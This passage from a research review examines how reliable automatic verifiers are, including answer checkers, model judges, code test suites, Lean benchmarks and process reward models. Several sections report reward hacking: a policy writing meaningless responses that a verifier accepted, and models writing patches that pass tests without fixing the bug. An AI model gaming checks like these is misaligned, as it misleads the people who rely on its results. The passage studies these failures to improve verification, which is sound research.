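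The researchers then trained the small DeepSeek verifier on examples of correct verification. On the answers that Math-Verify had rejected, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62, but it became a worse source of rewards. After about 450 training steps, the reward rose sharply while GPT-4o's assessment of the same responses fell, because the policy had learned to write meaningless responses that the verifier accepted. The best checkpoint reached 55.6, barely above the rule checker's result. In science, the policy scored 35.9, slightly below its 36.4 before any training.

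Accuracy on a fixed test set didn't predict this, because the test set contained models' genuine attempts at the problems, and few of those look like what a policy writes once it has found a weakness in the verifier. In separate tests with deliberately deceptive responses, even the original DeepSeek verifier was easy to fool, although the policy never learned how. Huang and colleagues suspect that a stronger policy would have.

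Discriminative verifiers were much harder to fool. One, xVerify, resisted nearly all the deceptive responses, and when the researchers used it in training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. The researchers argue that writing out reasoning makes generative verifiers easier to fool, because a deceptive response can steer that reasoning.

### Model verifiers across subjects

Two groups independently published benchmarks called VerifyBench in 2025. In both, the verifier receives a question, a reference answer and a response, and people labelled the responses.

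*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 1,000 questions with one right and one wrong response, so guessing scores 50%. Math-Verify, a mathematics checker, scored 86% on numerical answers and 76% on algebraic expressions, but did little better than guessing on multiple-choice questions (55%) and free text (52%). GPT-OSS-120B averaged 96% over all four types.

Yan and colleagues also assembled 1,000 harder responses, on which five strong models had split three to two. Accuracy fell to 88% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 93% to 73% for GPT-4o. Human annotators judged 709 of these responses wrong, so a verifier that rejected everything would have scored 71%, almost as high as GPT-4o.

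The same counts give a minimum for some false-positive rates. Microsoft's phi-4 got 434 of the hard responses wrong. At most 291 of those errors can be rejections of right answers, so if phi-4 gave a verdict every time, it accepted at least 143 of the 709 wrong ones, and its false-positive rate α was at least 0.20. The true figure is probably higher, though it applies only to responses chosen for being difficult to judge. Yan and colleagues noticed the same tendency to accept wrong answers while building the set, and report that it was stronger in larger models.

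*VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the other benchmark, which covers advanced questions in four subjects. *CompassVerifier* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents a third, VerifierBench, and a verifier also called CompassVerifier. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were correct.

| Verifier | Benchmark | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVerify-8B | Li's VerifyBench | 82 | physics 93, chemistry 96, biology 89 |
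| Qwen3-14B | Li's VerifyBench | 85 | physics 97, chemistry 93, biology 84 |
| CompassVerifier-32B | VerifierBench | 84 | science 92, general reasoning 92, knowledge 95 |
| GPT-4.1 | VerifierBench | 67 | science 88, general reasoning 85, knowledge 84 |

Three of the four verifiers did worst in mathematics, where automatic checking is most common. The type of answer probably explains much of this. Liu and colleagues found multiple-choice answers the easiest to verify, while general models struggled with formulas, answers in several parts and long sequences. Their accuracy figures are lower than they would be in everyday use, because they discarded responses on which weaker models already agreed. *SCI-Verifier* (2025) notes that VerifierBench and Yan's VerifyBench don't deliberately include equivalent rewritings of answers. It offers 2,500 items, across five fields, that do.

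Li and colleagues found that specially trained verifiers are strict, while general models are lenient. In mathematics, xVerify-8B, a specially trained verifier, accepted only 56% of the correct answers, while Qwen3-14B, a general model, accepted 80%. In each of the other subjects, xVerify-8B accepted 91% or more. More lenient verifiers accept more unusual but correct answers, but also more wrong ones.

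Language-model verifiers vary widely in how lenient they are. On 500 problems from MATH, Gupta and Joshi report that one such verifier accepted 34% of wrong answers (α = 0.34) and rejected 16% of correct ones (β = 0.16), while a rule checker had α = 0 and β = 0.10. Youden's J was therefore 0.50 for the model and 0.90 for the rule checker. But Gupta and Joshi also describe a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that had α = 0.02 and β = 0.39 on other data, which makes it stricter than most rule checkers in mathematics.

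Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, showed that some model judges accept responses with no content. Clear instructions help but may not remove the problem. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) describes a check in which GPT-OSS-20B accepted 3 of 60 blank answers despite instructions to reject incomplete answers and placeholders. A line of ordinary code can catch blank answers before they reach the judge, as the researchers' software does.

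### Programs that pass the tests

A test suite has the opposite weakness to a strict answer checker, since it passes a wrong program that gives the right output on every tested input. HumanEval, an early and widely used set of programming problems, had this fault. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded its tests 80-fold, pass@N scores fell by up to 19% to 29%, depending on N.

More tests aren't always more accurate, though. On MBPP, a similar problem set, the original tests accepted 15.3% of one model's programs that an extended suite rejected. When researchers inspected such cases, they found that only about half of the programs were wrong. The extended suite had rejected the other half even though they worked.

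Modern coding benchmarks involve more than writing a single function. In SWE-bench Verified, a model gets a real bug report from an open-source project and must write a patch that makes the project's tests pass. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, had language models try to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug, then compared the behavior of each patch that passed with that of the reference fix.

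When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote patches meant to fool the tests, the tests for 22.4% of 49 tasks accepted a patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%, averaged over three runs. Both models saw part of the reference fix, and without it the newer model's figure was 32.0%. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so these figures may overstate the number of tasks whose tests accept a wrong patch. If only differences on inputs mentioned in the bug report count, the newer model's figures fall to 21.8% with part of the reference fix and 10.2% without it. All of these rates will probably rise as attackers improve.

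Rajan also examined patches that models had written while trying to solve the task, all of which had passed their tests.

| Source of the accepted patches | Patches checked | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training data for SWE-agent-LM, a coding agent | 873 | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym training data | 485 | 5.4% |
| Open-SWE-Traces training data, October 2026 | 384 | 2.3% |
| Five leading models on the DeepSWE benchmark | 1,344 | 0.9% |

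These figures are much lower than the attack rates, and they're more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust a patch. Each is the share of accepted patches that were wrong, or one minus the precision. To calculate α, Rajan would also have needed to count the wrong patches that the tests rejected. Language models made all the final judgments, with no human labels. Using a second model's review of the SWE-agent-LM patches would raise their figure from 6.9% to 10.1%.

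Tests can also be too strict. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard SWE-bench Verified tasks, which found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. This can happen when a test requires a detail of the reference fix that the task description doesn't mention.

*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes a way to look for such tests in the 2,265 usable tasks of SWE-Gym, another training set. Two language models flag any condition in a test that might reject a correct patch. A coding agent then writes a patch that follows the task description but differs from the reference fix on that one detail, and runs the tests. The audit counts an error only if the tests reject that patch.

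Tests written by a language model can also be wrong. Rajan had a model write extra tests to block the wrong patches, and 61.9% of the tests that gave a clear result rejected the reference fix itself. Adding them without checking would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

### Proofs of the wrong statement

Formal proof checkers are the most reliable of these verifiers at the job they do. When Lean accepts a proof, a mathematician who trusts Lean can believe the result without following the argument, however long it is. They only have to confirm that the formal definitions and the final statement match the intended theorem.

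Many experts will closely read the formal statement of a famous theorem. But benchmarks contain hundreds or thousands of statements, many translated from English by language models, and few people read them all. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) ran automatic checks on five Lean benchmarks in 13 versions. The checks raised 4,833 warnings, 398 of which came with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. Neither number is an error rate, since many warnings are harmless and the versions overlap. Half of the 398 came from one benchmark, ProverBench, whose files declared 199 statements as axioms, which a prover can cite without proving.

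A problem in another benchmark, CombiBench, concerned a repeating sequence whose smallest period is N. An early Lean version expressed "smallest" by requiring that no number below N is a period. But shifting a sequence by zero places leaves it unchanged, so 0 counts as a period under Lean's definition. No positive N can meet the requirement, so the theorem's assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. A prover could derive the conclusion in a few lines without doing any of the intended mathematics, and Lean would correctly accept the proof. Requiring only that no positive number below N is a period would have prevented this.

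Misstatements can also make a problem impossible. One ProverBench theorem concerns integer solutions of x² + y² − 1 = 4xy, and concludes that

$$x + u\sqrt{3} = (2+\sqrt{3})^n$$

The source problem had already swapped x and u, and the Lean version then left out the definition u = y − 2x, so u and n can be anything. When x = 0, y = 1, u = 0 and n = 0, the equation holds but the conclusion becomes 0 = 1. Even a perfect prover would fail this problem, and the benchmark would count that as a failure of the prover.

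Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested two provers on 20 problems with unprovable statements, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three and the other solved two. On ProofNet, the provers' scores fell after human editors restored conditions that made its weakened statements harder. A benchmark can contain both unprovable and weakened statements, and their effects on the overall score can partly cancel out, so a plausible score is not evidence that the statements are sound.

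The software around the proof checker can fail too. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success on proofs that Lean's core had never checked. At least three of the proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug.

Mistranslation has also affected research mathematics. Aristotle, a theorem-proving system from the company Harmonic, proved a formal version of Problem 124 in a database of questions posed by Paul Erdős. The formal version was weaker than the question Erdős had intended, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

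## Why do step-by-step verifiers accept wrong steps?

Unlike Lean, a process reward model (PRM) judges steps written in ordinary prose, and it often accepts wrong ones. Lightman and colleagues give an example from their own PRM. Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of five colours. Alice puts a random ball into Bob's bag, Bob then puts a random ball into hers, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The language model correctly counted 5 × 6 = 30 possible exchanges. The PRM then accepted its mistaken claim that only five of them return the colour Alice gave, one for each colour, which led to an answer of 1/6. Bob has two balls of that colour by then and can return either, so ten exchanges work and the correct answer is 1/3.

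A careful student might also miss that error, but the same PRM accepted a line of algebra in which the policy subtracted 12x from only one side of an equation. Such errors stem largely from how developers make PRMs, and especially from where they get the step labels.

### How developers make a process reward model

Developers begin by splitting solutions into steps. Lightman and colleagues trained their policy to write one step per line. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, split solutions at blank lines. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *GenPRM* that splitting at blank lines disregards meaning and can cut a solution too finely, so they made the policy number its steps.

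Each step then gets a label y, which is 1 if the step is correct and 0 if it is wrong. If p is the PRM's probability that the step is correct, training reduces the cross-entropy loss, averaged over all labelled steps:

$$L = -\left[\,y\log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

When a PRM gives a step a score of 0.9, its loss is 0.1 if the step is correct and 2.3 if it is wrong. The loss is calculated for each step separately, without comparing steps.

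Human labellers produced Lightman's labels by marking each step positive, negative or neutral and stopping at the first negative. They could see the correct final answer but not a worked solution. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, covers 75,000 solutions. Its labels aren't perfect, since labellers qualified by matching the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on a screening test. The researchers also chose to tolerate some doubtful steps. They counted neutral steps as correct when they scored solutions, and labellers could use "neutral" for a step that was technically valid but subtly misleading.

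Finally, developers combine the step scores into one score for the whole solution, often by multiplying them or taking the minimum. With Lightman's process reward model, taking the minimum instead of the product lowered best-of-N accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points. The choice matters more when the labels come from a different source.

### Labels from finishing the solution

Human labels are expensive, so *Math-Shepherd* (2023) introduced an automatic substitute. A language model starts from the end of step t and finishes the solution k times. A program compares each final answer with the reference answer, and the step's score is the share that match:

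$$\hat c_t = \frac{\text{completions that reach the reference answer}}{k}$$

Researchers call this Monte Carlo estimation, which means estimating by random sampling. Developers can train the PRM on the share of completions that succeed, which is a soft label, or convert that share into a hard label of right or wrong. A common rule labels the step right if at least one completion succeeds. PRMs trained on such labels can be useful. When *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM chose among the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model already trained on the PRM's rewards, accuracy rose from 84.1% to 89.1% on GSM8K and from 33.0% to 43.5% on MATH.

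The trouble is that a model can often reach the right answer after a wrong step, either by repairing the mistake or by luck. Suppose it does so in 10% of completions. With eight completions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^8 \approx 0.57$$

so the rule labels this wrong step correct more often than not. Now take a correct step in a problem so hard that only 10% of completions succeed. The rule labels that step wrong with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. The label depends only on how often completions succeed, so it can't separate a bad step in an easy problem from a good step in a hard one.

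Sampling more completions doesn't solve this. With 64 completions, the rule would label nearly all such correct steps correct, but it would also label the wrong step correct 99.9% of the time. Requiring more successes would catch more wrong steps but mislabel more correct ones. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8, and their PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. They recommend labeling a step correct after a single success if a developer has to rely on Monte Carlo labels.

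*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared Monte Carlo labels with human ones and found errors in both directions. On problems that the completing model seldom solves, the labels tend to place the first error too early, because the model fails even when the steps so far are correct. When a strong model works on problems that it usually solves, the labels tend to place the error too late, because the model keeps recovering from the original mistake until later mistakes pile up. On these easier problems the label is usually only a few steps off, but it still marks some wrong steps as correct.

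Monte Carlo labels also change how developers should combine step scores. A PRM trained on them predicts whether the solution will reach a correct answer, as a value model does, so its latest score already takes the earlier steps into account. If it scores three successive steps 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, its latest estimate of success is 0.9, although the product is about 0.32 and the minimum is 0.5. Zhang and colleagues found that the last score worked best for PRMs with Monte Carlo labels, while the product and the minimum worked better for those with labels from people or a judge model. They add that using only the last score departs from the original purpose of a PRM.

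### Human, judge and Monte Carlo labels compared

To measure how well a PRM finds errors, researchers often use ProcessBench. It has 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, and people have marked the first wrong step in each flawed one. The verifier must name that step or report that every step is correct. Its score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,a_{\text{flawed}}\;a_{\text{correct}}}{a_{\text{flawed}} + a_{\text{correct}}}$$

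where a_flawed is the share of flawed solutions in which it names the right step, and a_correct is the share of correct solutions that it accepts. A verifier that accepts everything scores zero. One that rejects a flawed solution but blames the wrong step gets no credit, so 1 − a_flawed is not quite the false-positive rate α.

Zhang and colleagues used this test to compare 7-billion-parameter PRMs trained on different labels. For the judge labels, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model checked every step of the same solutions that had received Monte Carlo labels. The last column shows how often the solution the PRM chose from eight had the right final answer, averaged over seven problem sets.

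| Source of labels | Training samples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Monte Carlo, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The verifier trained on human labels was the best at finding errors and used the least data. Its advantage may not all come from the labels, because PRM800K, the human-labeled dataset, also contains different problems and solutions. The comparison between the judge's labels and Monte Carlo labels is cleaner because both were applied to the same solutions.

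The results for individual problem sets fit the arithmetic above. On grade-school problems, which the completing model solves easily, Qwen's Monte Carlo labels gave the best F1 of the four, 74.0. On the olympiad-level Omni-MATH, their F1 was 19.8, compared with 44.3 for human labels. The Monte Carlo PRM found the error in only 12% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions and rejected 46% of the correct ones. The judge-trained PRM leaned towards acceptance, passing 95% of the correct solutions but finding the error in only 22% of the flawed ones.

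### Why best-of-N gave the opposite ranking

The last column of the table ranks the two Qwen datasets and PRM800K in the reverse of their ProcessBench order. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to best-of-N experiments grading the chosen solution by its final answer. When a solution reaches the right answer through a faulty step, a PRM that correctly rejects it can score lower than one that overlooks the step. Such solutions are more common on harder problems, as the researchers' annotators also found, so the penalty is largest on the problems where step checking should be most useful.

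This can be tested directly on the 521 ProcessBench solutions that have a right answer but a wrong step. The PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd*'s labels found the wrong step in 19 of them, and the one trained on PRM800K found it in 174, about a third.

Some PRMs also behave much like outcome reward models. When a solution's score is the product or minimum of its step scores, the lowest step score has the most influence. Zhang and colleagues found that four of the public PRMs they examined, including *Math-Shepherd*'s, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so these PRMs often selected solutions by how plausible the answer looked.

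The reversal is weaker evidence than it sounds, because only one percentage point separates the three PRMs on best-of-8, and all three did worse than a simple majority vote, which scored 66.2%. *Math-Shepherd*'s labels came last on both tests. The experiment shows more clearly that PRMs can have similar best-of-8 accuracy even when their ability to find errors differs greatly. A developer who tunes a PRM on best-of-N alone could make it more likely to accept wrong steps without noticing.

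### Cleaner automatic labels

Monte Carlo sampling and a judge model tend to make different mistakes, so Zhang and colleagues kept only the solutions for which both placed the first error at the same step. This consensus filter discarded about 60% of the data. A PRM trained on the rest did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels.

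The researchers then generated 3 million samples, of which half passed the filter. The final PRM with 7 billion parameters scored 73.5, and the one with 72 billion scored 78.3. The smaller one found the wrong step in 290 of the 521 solutions with right answers, and the larger one in 342. The filter can't account for the whole improvement, since on the smaller dataset it only did as well as the judge's labels, and the researchers don't separate its effect from that of the extra data. Even the larger PRM scored below OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that reached 87.9 when asked to find the first error.

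Zhao and colleagues noticed that many steps with a Monte Carlo score above zero were wrong. For GenPRM, they therefore divided the success rate after each step by the rate before it, and labelled the step correct only if the ratio was at least 0.8. If 60% of completions succeed before a step and 10% after it, the ratio is 0.17 and the step is labelled wrong. The usual rule would label it correct, because it requires only one successful completion. The change raised F1 on ProcessBench only from 73.2 to 75.2, and a threshold of 1.0 lowered it to 72.3.

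Having the verifier write out its checks made a much larger difference. GenPRM, a generative verifier that also writes and runs a short program to check each step, scored 80.5 with eight checks per step. A version trained on the same data to answer only "Yes" or "No" scored 60.0. GenPRM needed just 23,000 training examples, all on problems from MATH.

Ding and colleagues tried to clean Monte Carlo labels without a stronger judge. Their method, SCAN, measures how often the completing model solves each problem from the beginning, and uses only problems that it solves often. It accepts right-answer solutions to those problems as correct without checking their steps, and runs completions only on the wrong-answer ones. Because the labels tend to place an error slightly late, SCAN softens the labels on the two steps before the apparent error. It sets each one to the success rate of completions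 from that step divided by the model's success rate on the whole problem, capped at 1. If the model solves a problem 60% of the time but succeeds in only 30% of completions after such a step, the label is 0.5 instead of 1.

With 197,000 samples, SCAN reached an average F1 of 59.1 on ProcessBench, above the 56.5 from PRM800K's human labels. The average hides a change in which errors the PRM makes:

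| Problem set | Flawed solutions, error found: PRM800K | SCAN | Correct solutions accepted: PRM800K | SCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53% | 73% | 95% | 91% |
| MATH | 48% | 59% | 90% | 74% |
| OlympiadBench | 36% | 44% | 87% | 48% |
| Omni-MATH | 30% | 38% | 86% | 53% |

SCAN finds more errors on every test set, but it rejects about half of the correct solutions to olympiad problems, and its overall lead comes entirely from the two easier sets. The PRM may reject these solutions because it was trained only on problems that a small model usually solves, and so mistakes difficult reasoning for errors. SCAN is still useful where human labels are unavailable, since Ding and colleagues report that a 1.5-billion-parameter model can supply the labels with 6% of the usual computation.

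### Most training steps are correct

*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes another cause, which would apply even if every label were accurate. The training data contain far more correct steps than wrong ones. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, though only 14.2% of the solutions are. One wrong step makes a whole solution incorrect, and the labellers stopped at the first one. If the first error is in step 5, the solution contributes four correct steps and one wrong one.

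The 14.2% figure is low because Lightman and colleagues deliberately gave labellers wrong-answer solutions that their current PRM rated highly, so it doesn't reflect the policy's typical success rate. In an early phase without this selection, 85.1% of solutions reached the correct answer. They estimated from a smaller experiment that choosing convincing wrong answers made labels about 2.6 times as efficient.

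A surplus of correct steps in the training data biases a process reward model (PRM) trained with cross-entropy towards accepting steps. If nothing in a step's wording helps the PRM judge it, the loss is lowest when the PRM outputs the share of correct steps in the training data, 0.73, so it accepts the step at a cut-off of 0.5. Lightman and colleagues noticed this bias in their PRM. When they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM gave it more than a 20% probability of being wrong.

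Agrawal and colleagues measured the bias on PRMBench, a collection of solutions with every step labeled, not just the first error. PRMBench groups its tests into simplicity (redundant and circular steps), soundness, and sensitivity to problems such as missing conditions. The table gives their results, with Youden's J calculated from the two rates.

| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (1 − β) | Wrong steps rejected (1 − α) | J |
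|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's 7B PRM | 95% | 31% | 0.26 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 96% | 21% | 0.17 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83% | 51% | 0.34 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52% | 74% | 0.26 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 58% | 0.41 |

Qwen's PRM, among the best of its size on ProcessBench, accepted 69% of the wrong steps in PRMBench. Its precision was still 89%, meaning that 89% of the steps it accepted were correct. But the reported rates imply that about 86% of all the steps in PRMBench are correct, so a verifier that accepted every step would have had a precision of about 86%.

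Not all of the steps behind that 69% are mathematically wrong. Qwen's PRM scored lowest on the simplicity tests, and a redundant step can be true. PRM800K can't fully explain this model's bias, because Zhang and colleagues trained the model on their own filtered data. One of Agrawal's experiments suggests that balancing the training data isn't enough to fix the bias. Further training with the ordinary loss, on equal numbers of correct and wrong steps, lowered the false-positive rate only from 69.3% to 67.3%.

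GenPRM errs in the opposite direction, rejecting almost half of the correct steps along with nearly three quarters of the wrong ones. Its J is equal to that of Qwen's PRM. Zhao and colleagues attribute its good results on ProcessBench mainly to finding more errors, so some strictness is unsurprising. Its labels may add to this strictness, since a valid step that makes the problem harder to finish can fall below the 0.8 ratio. Another possible cause is that PRMBench's solutions differ from the numbered ones GenPRM trained on. Whatever the cause, writing out the reasoning doesn't by itself give a PRM the right balance between strictness and leniency.

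### Comparing a right step with a wrong one

Agrawal and colleagues' remedy, PRISM, trains a PRM on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair continue the same unfinished solution, but one is right and the other wrong. If r⁺ and r⁻ are the PRM's scores for them, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma(r^{+} - r^{-}), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

PRISM's loss depends only on the difference between the scores of a right step and a wrong one. Suppose the process reward model gives 0.85 to the right step and 0.80 to a wrong one that differs by a small arithmetic slip. Cross-entropy pushes the 0.80 towards zero, which can also lower the scores of the sound reasoning that the two steps share. PRISM's loss widens the gap without requiring either score to reach a particular level.

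The researchers took about 26,000 such pairs from PRM800K. To get more, they used a later step from the same solution as the wrong continuation, which brought the total to about 220,000. They then introduced the pairs in order of difficulty. They dropped those in which the PRM scored the wrong step above the right one, because such pairs are hard to learn from reliably, although they are also the clearest cases of the fault the researchers wanted to correct.

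| Further training of Qwen's 7B PRM | Wrong steps accepted (α) | Correct steps rejected (β) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary loss, with later steps as wrong examples | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pair loss, PRM800K pairs only | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| Full PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% |

PRISM raises J from 0.26 to 0.40, so it does more than trade one kind of error for the other at the original rate. Raising the cut-off for acceptance could also have reduced α, but Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off for PRISM across a range of cut-offs. They prioritize reducing false positives because these limit best-of-N selection no matter how many solutions there are to choose from.

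Most of the reduction came after the researchers added the later steps, many of which are not wrong. Agrawal and colleagues give the example of a solution to a quadratic equation that states the final root before simplifying. They acknowledge that the root may be correct but count the step as invalid because it comes too early. Training on such steps teaches the PRM to penalise skipped work, which only some definitions of faulty reasoning include. A capable policy often combines several easy steps into one, and a PRM trained this way might reject the combined step. The threefold rise in β is at least consistent with that.

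PRISM's results on ProcessBench are less favourable. After three of its training stages, the PRM found the error in 73% of flawed MATH solutions, up from 67%, but accepted only 82% of correct ones, down from 91%. On OlympiadBench, it found the error in 59% of flawed solutions, up from 55%, but accepted only 73% of correct ones, down from 86%. Average F1 went from about 73 to about 72. PRISM makes this PRM stricter, but the evidence that it also makes the PRM better at judging steps comes mainly from PRMBench.

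### Steps that are provably wrong

In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, Chi and Wang (2026) avoid doubtful negative examples by creating the errors themselves. They start with a chain of logical deductions that a symbolic prover has confirmed. At a chosen step, they alter the conclusion, apply a rule in the wrong direction or corrupt a fact. For most kinds of error, they keep the example only if the prover confirms that the new conclusion can't be derived from the earlier steps. For errors in the structure of the argument, they check instead that the step breaks the intended direction or order of the rules.

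The prover also recalculates everything after the altered step as if that step were true. For example, from "all squares are rectangles" and "this shape is a square", a corrupted chain might conclude that the shape is not a rectangle, and then reason correctly from that. The location of the first error is therefore known exactly, and the later steps don't reveal the error by contradicting it. Finally, the researchers translate the correct and corrupted chains into ordinary language with the same names and background, so that a PRM can't distinguish them by style.

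PRMs trained on these pairs chose better solutions on seven tests of logical reasoning. With eight candidates per question, average accuracy rose from 52.8% to 59.1% for a Llama model and from 56.7% to 61.5% for a Qwen model. For the Qwen model, the best existing alternative trained on mathematics reached 61.0%, only 0.5 percentage points lower.

The benefit carried over to mathematics only weakly. The Llama model's F1 on ProcessBench rose from 4.1 to 10.0 with 5,000 training examples and to 19.2 with 20,000, far below the 56.5 that Zhang and colleagues obtained from human labels with a different base model. Chi and Wang point out that their templates limit the variety of errors. For example, the listed rules don't cover a policy's mistake in counting coloured balls.

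Chi and Wang also tested general models on 100 of the synthetic solutions. Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly but identified the first error in only 82.5% of solutions. GPT-5 scored 86.6% and 57.5%. Chi and Wang conclude that finding the first error takes more than ordinary step classification. However, a gap would be expected even if it took nothing more, because a verifier must classify several steps in a row correctly to find the first error. If it had an independent 94.1% chance of being right on each step, it would classify five in a row correctly only about 74% of the time.

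### Errors that become visible later

A standard PRM scores each step without using anything that comes after it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, argue that this makes some errors hard to catch. A mistaken step can look reasonable when it appears, and the first obvious error may be in a later step that builds on it. The PRM will then accept the mistaken step and mark the later one as wrong.

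Looking ahead to later steps can help actual verifiers, because they often judge whether a step looks plausible. A perfect verifier wouldn't need to look ahead, since a wrong step doesn't follow from what came before it. In PRO, a method from Wang and colleagues, a language model checks whether the earlier reasoning supports each step and whether that step supports the next one. Where the two answers conflict, the model examines that part of the solution in smaller pieces. It then lists possible sources of the error, repairs each one and checks whether the inconsistency disappears.

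With three of the four language models tested, PRO found the first error more often than a method that checks steps only in the forward direction, by 1 to 6 percentage points on 400 grade-school solutions from ProcessBench. With the fourth model, the two methods did equally well. PRO's advantage was larger on long chains of arithmetic. With one model, PRO scored 98% and forward checking 99% on the shortest problems, but on the longest PRO scored 57% and forward checking 47%. On 450 medical solutions, half of them with inserted errors, PRO found 8 to 15 points more of the errors but accepted 2 to 11 points fewer of the correct solutions.

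## How well do step verifiers trained on mathematics work in other subjects?

Nearly all of these PRMs were trained on mathematics problems. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several of them on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrote solutions to up to 150 questions per subject, and the PRMs were used to choose an answer by weighted majority vote.

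An ordinary majority vote counts each solution once towards its answer, while a weighted vote counts it in proportion to its PRM score, which here is its lowest step score. If three solutions answer B with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2, and one answers D with 0.9, D wins the weighted vote by 0.9 to 0.7.

The table shows how many percentage points each PRM added to an ordinary vote over 16 solutions. The Qwen PRM learned from PRM800K's human labels. Zeng and colleagues trained their own verifier, VersaPRM, on all 14 subjects.

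| Subject | Ordinary vote | *Math-Shepherd* PRM | Qwen PRM | VersaPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4% | +1.7 | +4.8 | +6.5 |
| Physics | 58.5% | +3.3 | +2.9 | +6.3 |
| Chemistry | 58.7% | +1.5 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Biology | 75.4% | 0.0 | +0.3 | +4.6 |
| Health | 63.4% | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.1 |
| Philosophy | 44.8% | −0.1 | +0.3 | +4.3 |
| History | 49.2% | +0.7 | +0.2 | +1.5 |
| Law | 35.9% | +1.3 | +0.4 | +7.9 |
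| All 14 subjects | 57.2% | +0.5 | +1.0 | +4.1 |

The mathematics PRMs helped in physics and chemistry but hardly at all in subjects with little calculation. In law, the Qwen PRM's gain over a majority vote was about half a question out of 145. (The paper's abstract gives its gain as 1.3 points, but in the full results that figure is for *Math-Shepherd*'s PRM.) A PRM that gave every solution the same score would reproduce the majority vote, so a gain near zero means that the scores barely helped to distinguish right answers from wrong ones. With best-of-N, which doesn't use a vote, the mathematics PRMs failed to beat a majority vote even in the subjects closest to mathematics.

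This is consistent with the good results that Lightman and colleagues had on recent school exams, because those exams covered only mathematics, physics and chemistry. They concluded that a PRM can tolerate a modest change of material, whereas moving from mathematics to law is a large change.

### Making step labels for fourteen subjects

Zeng and colleagues used language models instead of hired experts to make their multi-subject labels. The Llama model wrote 16 solutions to each of 5,750 other MMLU-Pro questions. A larger, 70-billion-parameter Llama model then read each solution alongside the reference answer and identified the first bad step, if it found one. Its instructions defined a bad step as one that is incorrect, hard to verify, off-topic or unhelpful in reaching a solution, and "incorrect" included contradicting the reference answer. The researchers discarded everything after the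 first bad step. The larger model found no bad step in 44% of the 84,098 usable solutions.

The researchers checked a sample of 90 solutions by hand. They agreed with 83% of the labelling model's judgements that a solution was entirely correct and 70% of its judgements that a solution contained an error. They estimate that about 75% of the solutions have correct labels. When they removed the reference answer and the definitions from the model's instructions, their agreement with the "entirely correct" judgements fell to 7%.

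The experiment removed both at once, so it doesn't show which mattered more. But the labels probably depend heavily on the answer key, which is a concern because having the reference answer did not help Yeadon's verifiers find errors in solutions with correct final answers.

VersaPRM could also have benefited just from training on questions in MMLU-Pro's format. To test this, the researchers trained one PRM on only the mathematics part of their data and another on a random sample of the same size from all subjects. The PRM trained on all subjects did slightly better in mathematics and better in the other subjects. The variety of subjects therefore helped, though this doesn't show that the step labels helped.

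### One verdict or many

Lee and colleagues tested the value of step labels by training discriminative and generative versions of an ORM and a PRM on Zeng's questions and solutions. All four verifiers started from the same 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. The ORMs learned from the final answers and the PRMs from Zeng's step labels.

The researchers first ran the comparison in mathematics, using PRM800K and smaller base models. The discriminative PRM chose better solutions than the discriminative ORM, as in Lightman's study. Both generative verifiers did better still, and the generative ORM slightly outperformed the generative PRM. The ORMs had unusually good labels in this test, because the researchers counted a solution as correct only if the human labellers had approved every step.

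Across the 14 subjects, the discriminative PRM lost its advantage. The table shows the share of questions answered correctly when best-of-16 was applied to solutions from three policies. The last column shows the share of questions for which at least one of the 16 solutions had the right answer.

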